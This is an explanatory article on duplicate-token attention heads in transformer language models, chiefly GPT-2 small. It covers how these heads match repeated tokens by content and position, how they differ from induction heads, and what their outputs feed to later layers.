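# Duplicate-token heads in transformers: how they work and how they differ from induction heads

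## What is a duplicate-token head?

A duplicate-token head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It attends from a repeated token, such as a word, back to an earlier occurrence of that token. In the sentence "When Anna called, Anna was crying", it attends from the second "Anna" back to the first. Most of what researchers know about these heads comes from GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is small enough for them to study one head at a time.

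### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text. A word may be one token or several: in an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". The space before a word usually belongs to the token, which has odd effects. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the case of "Ralph", a single token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. So a duplicate-token head responds to a repeated token, which is not always the same thing as a repeated word. (The sample sentence begins with "When" for this reason. An "Anna" at the very start of a text would lack the space, and the two mentions would not be the same token.)

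The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this vector starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position in the text. Twelve layers then read from the stream and add to it. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each stream separately. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

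Attention in GPT-2 is causal, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first "Anna" cannot attend to the second, so information about the repetition can appear only in the residual streams from the second "Anna" onwards.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as a head receives it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leaving aside the rescaling of the vector that comes first, a head computes

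$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}.$$

The left-hand formula gives the attention weight $a_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of two smaller matrices, one that turns $x_i$ into a query and one that turns $x_j$ into a key. The score is high where the query and key match. The constant $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The right-hand formula gives the head's output $o_i$, a weighted average of the earlier streams after each has passed through $W_{OV}$, the product of a value matrix and an output matrix. The model adds $o_i$ to the stream at position $i$.

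Suppose, as a made-up example, that every word and the comma are one token each. At the second "Anna", in position 5, a head's scores are 6 for the first "Anna", 3 for the second "Anna" itself, and 1 each for "When", "called" and the comma. The softmax turns these into weights of about 93% on the first "Anna", 5% on the second and under 1% on each of the rest. The head's output is then very nearly the first "Anna"'s stream multiplied by $W_{OV}$.

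A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token has repeated. Elhage and colleagues saw heads default to certain tokens whose value vectors are so small that the head moves very little information.

The two formulas describe separate operations. The QK circuit (query and key weights) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (value and output weights) determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In their simplified models, which have attention heads but no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and only the OV circuits are left to explain. A researcher can therefore know exactly where a duplicate-token head attends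 and still not know what information it passes on.

### Three heads on one pattern

Researchers describe these heads on the pattern [A][B] ... [A], where a token A occurs, B follows it, and A later comes round again.

- A **duplicate-token head** attends from the second [A] to the first [A].
- An **induction head** attends from the second [A] to [B], the token that followed A last time, and promotes [B] as the next token.
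- A **previous-token head** attends from each token to the one immediately before it, and so from [B] to the first [A].

When "Dursley" recurs in a text, a duplicate-token head at the second "D" attends to the first "D", while an induction head there attends to the first "urs". The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. According to Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, this is why induction heads do not occur in single-layer models.

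Individual heads go by layer and number, both counted from zero: head 3.0 is the first head in the fourth layer of GPT-2 small.

### How heads build on one another

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that includes the outputs of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, depending on whether the earlier output enters the later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what information it moves. Two heads linked by V-composition act much like one "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

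Duplicate-token heads are the textbook example of V-composition, whereas previous-token heads are linked to induction heads by K-composition. *Talking Heads* (2024) illustrates V-composition with heads 3.0 and 7.9 of GPT-2 small. At the second mention of a name, head 3.0 attends to the first mention and writes to the residual stream. From the end of the sentence, head 7.9 attends to the second mention and carries forward what head 3.0 wrote there. The output of head 7.9 then enters the queries of heads such as 9.9, which promote whatever name they attend to, and makes them attend less to the repeated name. This last step is Q-composition, and heads that play the role of 7.9 are called S-inhibition heads.

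One can estimate composition from the weights alone. For two OV matrices the measure is the size of their product divided by the product of their sizes,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{1} W_{OV}^{2} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{1} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{2} \rVert_F},$$

where the subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high value means that the second head reads from the directions to which the first one writes. It does not tell anyone whether the connection matters for a given sentence. To find that out, researchers intervene on the model while it runs.

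### Knockout and path patching

A knockout replaces a component's output with something uninformative and records how the model's prediction changes. The crude version sets the output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a fixed offset, so they used the average over a set of reference sentences instead. These had the same grammatical template as the test sentences, but contained three unrelated names rather than two names with one repeated. This matters for duplicate-token heads because the average keeps the grammar but loses the fact that a name has appeared before.

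A head may contribute to the output even if knocking it out has little effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally put the right name into the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

Path patching is narrower because it changes one head's effect only on chosen later components. The researcher first runs the model on two inputs, such as a sentence with a repeated name and the same sentence with three different names, and stores all activations. In a further run on the original sentence, every attention head keeps its stored output except the head under study, which gets its output from the other sentence. The MLPs recompute, and the researcher records the input that the chosen receiver (the values of a later head, for instance) would now get. In a last run, the researcher gives the receiver this altered input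 and lets everything after it run normally. If the prediction gets worse, the path from the head to the receiver carried information that the model was using.

Tests of this kind can contradict a plausible account of how heads connect. Wang and colleagues patched paths into the queries of GPT-2 small's induction heads, at the repeated name, and found no significant effect. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later assumed that the model's duplicate-token heads influence those queries. The patching result is the better guide unless a new measurement contradicts it.

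### Same-token attention before it had a name

Researchers had noticed attention between identical words some years earlier in BERT, a Google model that predicts masked words and whose tokens can attend in both directions. In *Deconstructing BERT*, Vig (2019) gave the model two sentences, "I went to the store" and "At the store, I bought fresh strawberries". In one head, the first "store" put most of its attention on itself and the second "store". In another, the second "store" attended mainly to the first. Vig labelled the pattern attention to "identical/related words" and noted that the first head also spread attention over many other words. Vig called these readings preliminary. They came from looking at plots, and the article shows only one pair of sentences.

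Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, were more systematic, running 1,000 Wikipedia passages through all 144 heads of a model of the same size. Two of their findings come close to duplicate-token attention but don't quite match it. The first concerns [SEP], a marker that BERT's input format places after each of two passages, so that it occurs twice. In heads that attended heavily to [SEP], the strongest attention to it came from [SEP] itself, with over 90% of each marker's attention going to itself and the other copy. This is literally attention between copies of a token, but from the fifth layer on, gradient measurements indicated that changing the attention to [SEP] hardly altered BERT's output. Clark and colleagues interpreted this attention as a way for a head to do nothing. Inferring a head's function from its attention pattern can therefore be misleading.

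They also found a head, labelled 5-4, that links mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, against 52% for a rule that takes the nearest mention with the same main word. The gap was widest for common-noun phrases, at 58% against 40%. It is not obvious how a head that only matched identical tokens could beat that rule by so much, and Clark and colleagues suggest that this head may also match synonyms.

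Researchers also found previous-token heads in the same period. Clark and colleagues counted four in BERT that gave more than half their attention to the preceding token. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows one in GPT-2 at layer 4, head 11. Wang and colleagues later listed head 4.11 as one of their two previous-token heads. This is presumably the same head, if both papers count from zero.

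### Where the name comes from

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "duplicate token head" in November 2022. They were studying how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). Using path patching, they traced the answer backwards from the output and found four heads that act at the second "John" and feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. Two of the four attended to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. The other two, 0.1 and 3.0, attended to the first "John" itself.

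They hypothesised that these two heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and "copy the position of this previous occurrence to the current position". In the Anna sentence, such a head would record at position 5 that the same token is at position 2, or three places back, without needing to copy the name itself.

The evidence for the attention pattern in this definition is stronger than the evidence for the copying of positions. Wang and colleagues tested the attention pattern by running the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, so that grammar and meaning could not help, and heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three that attended most strongly to the earlier copy. Their patching experiments suggested that the information copied was position rather than the identity of the name, but these experiments altered the duplicate-token and induction heads together, so they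 cannot show what a duplicate-token head contributes by itself. The researchers say they did not have time to check whether the QK matrix, applied to the token embeddings, detects matches, or whether the OV matrix copies from the position embeddings. In their summary of the circuit, however, they state as fact that duplicate-token heads write positions.

Most later papers define duplicate-token heads by their attention pattern and either omit the copying of positions or treat it separately. Ferrando and colleagues' survey defines the heads by where they attend and presents the copying of positions as a hypothesis from Wang and colleagues. *Talking Heads* requires only that the head attend from the second "A" to the first in "A B A". Other papers change the pattern itself. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes heads that focus on the first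 instance of a repeated *name*, while *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) says head 0.1 "recognizes repeating patterns", which could also describe an induction head.

Whether head 0.10 of GPT-2 small counts as a duplicate-token head depends on the definition. It attends from a repeated name to its first mention, which satisfies the definition that mentions only names, but it does not stand out in a test on random tokens. It also spreads some attention over the tokens between the two mentions, and Wang and colleagues called it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head. On ordinary web text, it attends strongly to the current token but shifts to an earlier copy when that token is a name.

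## How does the head find the earlier copy, by content or by position?

A head can select a position by which token is there (content addressing) or by where it is in the sequence (positional addressing). The earlier copy of a token may be three places back or three hundred, so a duplicate-token head cannot find it by position alone and has to match content. Position still influences how the head divides its attention among the matching tokens, which always include the current token.

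### The attention score in four terms

In the first layer of a model with learned position embeddings, the residual stream at position $i$ is just $e_i + p_i$, the token's embedding plus the position's embedding. Putting this sum into both the query and the key, and leaving normalisation aside for now, splits the attention score into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}_{\text{token-token}} + \underbrace{e_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}}_{\text{token-position}} + \underbrace{p_i W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-token}} + \underbrace{p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-position}}$$

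The token-token term depends only on the two tokens, and the position-position term depends only on their positions. The two mixed terms can make a particular token attend more to particular positions, or a particular position attend more to particular tokens.

A duplicate-token head needs a token-token term that is large when the two tokens are equal and small when they differ. In a table of this term for every pair of vocabulary tokens, the high values would lie along the diagonal, where each token is paired with itself. The weights can produce this pattern by mapping a token to nearly the same vector as a query and as a key. The dot product is then large for matching tokens, because their vectors are nearly identical, and near zero for tokens whose vectors are unrelated.

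A previous-token head can ignore the tokens and use a position-position term that peaks at $j = i - 1$. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines such a head, 0.3, in a two-layer model without MLPs. One pass uses only position embeddings and another uses only token embeddings, with scores averaged over random tokens. With positions alone, the previous token scores highest, followed by the current token and the token two places back, which score about the same. After the softmax, almost all the attention goes to the previous token, except that position 1, oddly, does not attend to position 0. With tokens alone, the score is flat except for a higher value at the beginning-of-text marker. When the model has both embeddings, the head splits its attention mainly between the previous token and that marker.

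The strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small are in later layers and work less directly. The attention of head 4.11 barely changes when each group of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged position embedding. Earlier heads such as 2.2 seem to give higher scores to later positions but lower scores to keys that resemble the current token, including the current token's own key. Since these heads cannot see later tokens, the previous token gets the highest score. Head 4.11 then seems to use what these earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. So even previous-token heads can use a content match, but with the opposite sign from a duplicate-token head.

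### Do the weights detect equal tokens?

Wang and colleagues left open whether the QK matrices of their duplicate-token heads detect equal tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) answered much of this question for the first layer of GPT-2 small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, while studying how the model joins the pieces of a split word such as "Liber" and "tarian". Most of their analysis uses only the model's weights.

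Their formula has six terms, two of which come from the bias vector that GPT-2 adds to each query. These two terms raise or lower the score of each target token and position by a fixed amount, whatever the current token is. GPT-2 also has a bias in the keys, but it adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The formula also includes layer normalisation, which divides each stream by its standard deviation before the head reads it. Rare tokens in GPT-2 have embeddings with a larger variance, so without this division a rare token would tend to match itself more strongly than a common one just because its vector is longer.

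Kamoda and colleagues plotted the token-token term for a random sample of tokens. Head 0.1 has a clear diagonal, with scores that run from −47 to 127 and are highest where a token is paired with itself. Head 0.7, which helps to join split words, has no diagonal, and its scores run only from −35 to 31. They also removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing the mixed terms made little difference in heads 0.1 and 0.7, the two they discuss most.

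This is good evidence that head 0.1 matches equal tokens, but it doesn't show how many tokens in the vocabulary match themselves most strongly. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives such a figure for another head of GPT-2 small, 10.7, which attends to earlier occurrences of a token that the model is about to predict. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token, used as the query, scored higher with itself as the key than with any other token. Kamoda and colleagues give no such figure for head 0.1, and some of their examples suggest that it also matches related tokens. When the current token is " Obama", " Barack" has the third-highest token-token score in head 0.1 out of all 50,257 tokens, and "President" has the eighth. These ranks don't show the size of the gap, so both tokens may still score far below " Obama" itself.

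The evidence for heads 0.5 and 0.10 is less direct. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token-token scores pick out the tokens that often come just before the current one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A head that matches identical tokens should score low, because a word seldom follows itself. Head 0.5 scored 0.29, the lowest of the twelve heads, while head 0.1 scored 0.40 and head 0.10 scored 0.62. But head 0.9 also scored 0.40, so a low score does not identify a duplicate-token head.

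The four-term formula is exact only in the first layer, and head 3.0 reads a stream that three layers have already added to. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) instead splits the weight matrices of GPT-2 small into many small components. At the second "John" in an IOI sentence, the components that contributed most to head 3.0's attention to the first "John" responded mainly to "John" tokens, and removing them weakened that attention considerably. This suggests that head 3.0 also matches by content, though the evidence covers only one name.

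A head can also match by content and avoid equal tokens. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes head 1.5 of GPT-2 small, which attends from "cat" to "dog" and from "red" to "green", but not from "red" to another "red", nor to variants such as "RED". Replacing the position embeddings with their average had almost no effect on it. The difference lies in the sign of the match. When a vector $x$ meets itself, only the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ counts, and the score is

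$$x\, W_{QK}\, x^{\top} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (x \cdot u_k)^2,$$

where the $u_k$ are the eigenvectors of that symmetric part and the $\lambda_k$ are its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues raise the score of a token with itself and negative ones lower it. In head 1.5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues that the analysis computes are negative. Setting them to zero, or flipping their sign, raised the scores on the diagonal while related words continued to match. A duplicate-token head needs the positive contributions to win for nearly every token.

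### The current token also matches

At the second "Anna", the token-token term is the same for the first "Anna" and for the second "Anna" itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a head can see 50 positions: the current token, one earlier copy and 48 unrelated tokens. Matches score 6 and everything else scores 0. The earlier copy then gets

$$\frac{e^6}{2e^6 + 48} \approx 0.47$$

of the attention, and the current token gets as much again. A stronger match would not help, because two equal scores can never give either token more than half. If something lowers the self-match to 3, the earlier copy gets

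$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^3 + 48} \approx 0.86.$$

The same arithmetic gives the weights when there are several earlier copies or none.

| Earlier copies | Self-match score | Each earlier copy | Current token | All unrelated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 6 | – | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 0.29 | 0.71 |

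In the first layer, only position can separate the two matches. Let $e$ be the embedding that the current token at $i$ shares with its copy at $j$. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

$$s_{ij} - s_{ii} = (e + p_i)\, W_{QK}\, (p_j - p_i)^{\top}.$$

The token-token and position-token terms are the same for the self-match and the earlier copy, because both keys contain the same token. The difference between the two scores therefore depends on the difference between the two position embeddings. GPT-2's query bias adds another term that depends on this difference. A head could lower its self-match through a position-position term that is low at $j = i$ and higher further back. Negative eigenvalues like those in head 1.5 would not help, because they lower the earlier copy's score too.

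By a later layer, the residual streams of the two "Anna"s differ because the second contains whatever earlier heads wrote there about the first. Head 3.0 could use that difference to tell the earlier copy from the current token, but whether it does is an open question.

The first-layer heads of GPT-2 small show little sign of a lowered self-match. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) measured attention on 100 sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". On average, head 0.1 put 0.478 of its attention on the first occurrence of a repeated token, and head 0.5 put 0.452. Both are close to the even split in the first row of the table. Balogh does not report how much attention stayed on the current token, so the even split is an inference, though the simplest one from these figures.

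### Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10

Three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small attend to repeated tokens, but distance affects each one differently. In head 0.1, attention to a copy falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Head 0.5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all the copies, with only a slight decline. Oddly, it also seems to group full stops, commas and " and" together, as if they were copies of one another. Head 0.10, the "fuzzy" one, gives only about a quarter of its attention to repeats, and only to nearby ones. When *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) repeated the classification by Wang and colleagues, it replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5 because 0.5 had the largest score for attending to repeated tokens.

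Judging by the weights, the decay in head 0.1 seems to come from the term in the attention score that combines the query bias with the position embedding. Kamoda and colleagues found that this term rises almost linearly towards later positions over nearly the whole range. The softmax turns this linear slope in the score into an exponential decay in the attention. If the score falls by 0.05 per token of distance, a copy 10 tokens back gets about four and a half times as much attention as one 40 tokens back. The slope also favours the current token over every earlier copy, which worsens the self-match problem.

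The position-position term in head 0.1 varies by about 40 points when the current token is at position 500. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ before the softmax reduces this to about 5 points, which can still change the ratio of attention between two copies by a factor of almost 150. The token-token scores span about 22 points after the same division. Position can therefore decide between two copies, but a strong match can still outscore a nearby token that does not match.

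Balogh's results on ordinary text fit this difference between the heads. He divided each head's attention to an earlier copy by its attention where no token repeats. On the constructed sentences, the ratio was 146 for head 0.1 and 74 for head 0.5. On 761 Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens each, with nearly 36,000 repeated pairs in total, it was 49 for head 0.1 and 54 for head 0.5. Fading attention over distance would explain the much larger drop for head 0.1, since copies in the longer passages are often further apart. Balogh instead attributes the drop to common words such as "the", which repeat often. The data are not enough to decide between the two explanations.

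When a token has several earlier copies, the head's total attention to them increases, but each copy gets less. In the table, three copies get 0.73 in total, or 0.24 each. Head 0.5 therefore passes on something like an average over all the occurrences, while head 0.1 mostly reflects the latest ones, including the current token. This affects the information available to later layers about where the token occurred before.

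### When nothing earlier matches

When there is no earlier copy, the self-match lets a head attend to the current token instead. In the invented example, a head with a self-match of 6 keeps 0.89 of its attention there. Head 0.1 seems to work this way. Kamoda and colleagues ran GPT-2 on web text and found that at position 500 this head attends mostly to the current token, whereas its position terms alone would have spread the attention over the nearest few tokens.

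A head with a lowered self-match cannot default to the current token in this way. In the last row of the table, 71% of the attention goes to tokens unrelated to the current one. Such a head may need another default, usually the first token of the text. Head 1.5 attends to a start marker whenever the text contains no related word. Kamoda and colleagues found that the embedding of the first position in GPT-2 small has an exceptionally large variance, which could support this kind of default. Layer normalisation divides the first position's score by a large number, so a score that would otherwise be strongly negative ends up close to zero, which can make it the highest in the row. In longer texts, the scores of nearby tokens may rise above it.

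Balogh tested whether head 3.0 responds only to repeats. He filled part of a 200-token text with distinct words, then added words that had not occurred before, and counted a false positive whenever an added word put more than 0.1 of its attention on the earlier words. Head 3.0 had a false-positive rate of 100%, even with only five distinct words, and Balogh concluded that it attends to all earlier content without testing for repeats. But a duplicate-token head with a lowered self-match would also fail this test, because its attention has to go somewhere when nothing matches. In Balogh's own sentences, head 3.0 gave 0.277 of its attention to a true copy and only 0.005 to a random earlier position when there was no repeat. A head that attended to everything equally would not show this difference.

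### Near-copies

" Red" and " red" are different tokens, and the formula does not make them match. How strongly a head responds to a near-copy depends on how close the two tokens' embeddings are and how sharply the head's weights separate them. Balogh took 100 words and replaced the second occurrence of each with words at ten levels of cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. At a nominal similarity of 0.9, attention fell to 17% of its level for an exact copy in head 0.5 and to 44% in head 0.1. It had reached the background level by a similarity of 0.5 in head 0.5 and 0.4 in head 0.1. For synonyms such as "physician" after "doctor", head 0.5 gave about 1% of the attention it gives to an exact copy, and head 0.1 gave 8%.

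The upper end of this scale is questionable. Balogh's example for "chapter" gives "sections" a similarity of 0.9, but "section" is listed as a synonym, and he puts the average similarity of synonyms at only 0.4 to 0.5. He used the nearest real English word to each similarity level, and many words may have had no match very close to 0.9. If so, the heads respond more strongly to very similar tokens than the figures suggest.

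Balogh's test did not treat capitalised forms as a separate category. Head 1.5 gives an indirect hint that they might match, because it suppresses "RED" and " Red" along with "red", which means that its weights treat these forms as nearly the same token. But heads 0.1 and 0.5 read the embeddings before the first MLP has transformed them, so they may not do the same. Head 0.5 also groups commas, full stops and " and", so two tokens can match without being similar in spelling or meaning. Balogh's sentences would not reveal this grouping, because the words they repeated were content words.

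### How can 64 dimensions separate 50,000 tokens?

To find an earlier copy by content, a head only needs each token to match itself clearly better than it matches the other tokens in the text. The token vectors don't have to be exactly at right angles to each other, which would be impossible for the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, but each head compares queries and keys in only 64 dimensions, where at most 64 vectors can all be at right angles.

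Sixty-four dimensions are enough to tell 50,000 tokens apart by content. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.125 of zero, and the closest of 50,000 random directions to a given one will have a similarity of about 0.5. Suppose a perfect match scores 16, which is roughly the highest token-token score in head 0.1 after the division by 8. A typical unrelated token then scores within about 2 of zero, and the most similar of the 50,000 scores about 8. The softmax would give that token around 0.03% of the weight of the true match. Real embeddings are not random, and related words lie closer together than this, which is why near-copies draw more mistaken attention than unrelated words.

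Balogh compares these heads to Bloom filters. A Bloom filter records a set of items in a fixed number of bits, and as the set grows it produces more false positives, matching items that were never added. Balogh calculates a false positive rate above 94% for a 64-bit filter with 180 items. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 had rates of only 4.0% and 0.7% with 180 distinct words, and he leaves their higher capacity unexplained. The result is less strange than the comparison makes it look, because an attention head keeps a separate 64-dimensional key for every earlier token and compares the query with each of them. Its memory therefore grows with the text, whereas a Bloom filter stores the whole set in one fixed-size array. A third head, 1.11, follows the Bloom filter curve, with a rate that climbs from 63% at five distinct words to 100% at fifty. However, the fit has only five points, and a head that responds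 to loosely related words could give a similar curve.

### What rotary position encoding changes

Many newer models don't add position embeddings to the stream. They use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next, and others hardly rotate at all. The four-term formula doesn't apply to these models because they have no separate position vector. Kamoda and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3 also have no query bias, so the two extra terms disappear.

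*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the rotary score with complex numbers. In ordinary notation, and apart from a constant scale, the score between two tokens at distance $\Delta = i - j$ is

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_r A_r \cos(\theta_r \Delta + \varphi_r).$$

Here $A_r$ is the product of the query and key lengths in pair $r$, $\varphi_r$ is the angle between them before any rotation, and $\theta_r$ is how far the pair turns per token. Content determines $A_r$ and $\varphi_r$, while distance enters only through $\Delta$.

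The most direct way to build a same-token match is to give each token identical query and key vectors in a first-layer head. Every $\varphi_r$ is then zero, and the score of a copy is $\sum_r A_r \cos(\theta_r \Delta)$. No cosine exceeds 1, so this score is never higher than the score at distance zero. Such a head always has the self-match problem, because the current token matches at least as well as any earlier copy.

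How far back a match survives depends on which pairs carry it. A pair that turns by one radian per token has reversed the sign of its score three tokens back, since $\cos 3 \approx -0.99$. A pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token still gives 0.9996 of its original score at 300 tokens. A rotary duplicate-token head would therefore work best with its match in the slow pairs. The fast pairs could also lower the self-match. Suppose the slow pairs give every copy about 6, and the fast pairs have query and key pointing in opposite directions, so that together they subtract 3 at distance zero. The self-match then drops to 3. Further back, the fast pairs fall out of phase and largely cancel, so the score returns to about 6. This reproduces the second row of the table, except for some interference with very near copies.

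Evidence from trained models supports this division between slow and fast pairs, though not yet for duplicate-token heads specifically. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds that Google's Gemma 7B builds positional attention patterns from the fastest pairs. The model uses the slowest pairs most, and the paper suggests that these may carry meaning. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, reports that in every head of the rotary models studied, the frequencies the head uses correspond closely to whether it attends by position or by content. Limiting the frequencies available to the heads changed how well models did on tasks that needed only position or only content, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

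A drawback of this division is that pairs that turn too fast to carry a match over long distances are of little use for finding a distant copy. *Chimera* (2026), a paper mainly about image and video models, points out that rotary encoding makes position and content share the same query and key dimensions. In *AdaRoPE* (2026), a model with one layer and one head learned a synthetic retrieval task, and the useful frequencies depended on how far back the head had to look. Letting the model learn its frequencies gave clearly higher accuracy than fixing them in advance. For heads that retrieve related tokens from far back, *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses only the slow pairs to choose which tokens to attend to.

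*LLM Biases* (2026) derives that, under rotary encoding, two identical keys at different distances generally get different attention scores, but distance alone does not decide which one scores higher. A rotary head therefore need not prefer the nearest of several earlier copies. Balogh found four heads that respond strongly to repeated tokens in Pythia-160M, a small model that applies rotary encoding to only part of each query and key. He did not examine whether these heads match tokens using the rotated or the unrotated dimensions.

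## What does the head write after it has found the earlier copy?

A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier token that is identical to the current one. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads use the output of these heads, even though copying the earlier token seems to add nothing. At the second "Anna", for example, the residual stream already encodes the current token as "Anna".

The head could write a flag, which is a vector that marks the current token as a repeat regardless of which token it is. It could also write the position of the earlier copy, as Wang and colleagues proposed, or strengthen the token's identity by writing it a second time. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the formulas imply that a duplicate-token head writes identity and position but no flag. By layer 3, the evidence favours a flag, which sometimes also depends on the words next to the earlier copy.

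### The output of a first-layer head

With $c_j$ for the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the first-layer stream $e_j + p_j$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, c_j\, (e_j + p_j)\, W_{OV}.$$

(GPT-2 also has a bias in its values, but because the attention weights add up to one, this bias adds the same vector to every output.)

Suppose now that the head attends only to copies of the current token, including the current token itself. Call this set of positions $J$. Every position in $J$ has the same token embedding $e$, so the copies differ only in their position embeddings and normalisation factors.

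The normalisation factors turn out to be nearly equal. After centring, the factor is $\sqrt{768}$ divided by the length of the vector, where 768 is the number of dimensions in the stream. Token and position embeddings in GPT-2 small are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, so the squared length of their sum is close to the sum of their squared lengths. Beyond position 100, the position embeddings all have a length of about 3.35. The factor then depends only on the token:

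$$c(e) \approx \frac{\sqrt{768}}{\sqrt{\lVert e \rVert^2 + 3.35^2}}.$$

Taking this factor and the shared embedding out of the sum gives

$$o_i \approx c(e) \Big( e + \sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}\, p_j \Big) W_{OV}.$$

The token's embedding appears exactly once, however many copies there are, and the position embeddings appear as an average weighted by attention. If the token has no earlier copy, the head attends only to the current position and writes $c(e)(e + p_i)W_{OV}$. Subtracting this from the output for a repeated token leaves

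$$c(e) \Big( \sum_{j \in J} a_{ij}\, p_j - p_i \Big) W_{OV}.$$

A first-layer head of this kind writes the token's identity just as strongly at the token's first occurrence as at its fifth, so the strengthened embedding doesn't indicate whether the token is repeated. Only the position part of the head's output changes from one occurrence to the next.

Take a token that occurs at positions 200 and 500, and a head that splits its attention evenly between them. At position 500 it writes

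$$c(e) \left( e + \tfrac{1}{2} p_{200} + \tfrac{1}{2} p_{500} \right) W_{OV}.$$

If a later component reads position on a linear scale, this output gives it the value for position 350. A token at position 350 that has never occurred before gives it the same value, so the component can detect the repeat only if it also has the current position to compare with.

There may be an exception, because position embeddings need not lie on a straight line, and the average of two may not resemble the embedding of any single position. If they lay on a circle, for instance, the average of two points would fall inside it. A component that could distinguish such an average from a single position's embedding could detect a repeat from the head's output alone, but it is an open question whether GPT-2 small has one.

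The approximation is much more accurate for heads 0.1 and 0.5 than for the "fuzzy" head 0.10. Even for head 0.5, it is inaccurate at commas, where the head's output should contain a blend of the embeddings of all tokens it groups with commas. The formula also implies that the position signal is weaker for tokens whose embeddings have large norms, because $c(e)$ is smaller for them. In GPT-2, these tend to be rare words, whose repetition one might expect to be the most informative.

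### How neuron 1168 turns positions into a repeat signal

The MLP in the first layer runs after the attention heads and takes as input their combined output and the original embeddings, so it has both the average position of the copies and the current position. One of its 3,072 neurons, number 1168, seems to combine the two positions to detect repeated tokens.

Multiplying each position embedding by head 0.5's OV matrix and then by a neuron's input weights gives a number $P(j)$ for every position $j$, which measures how much attention to position $j$ would raise or lower the neuron's input. For the neurons with the largest values overall, $P$ is close to a straight line that crosses zero around position 500. For neuron 1168, the line slopes downwards, so attention to an earlier position raises the input.

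That slope alone is not enough to detect a repeated token. In the example, head 0.5 contributes the average of $P(200)$ and $P(500)$, which is higher than the $P(500)$ it would contribute without the earlier copy. But for a token at position 100 with no earlier copy, it contributes $P(100)$, which is higher still. A neuron that read only head 0.5 would respond mostly to tokens near the beginning of the text.

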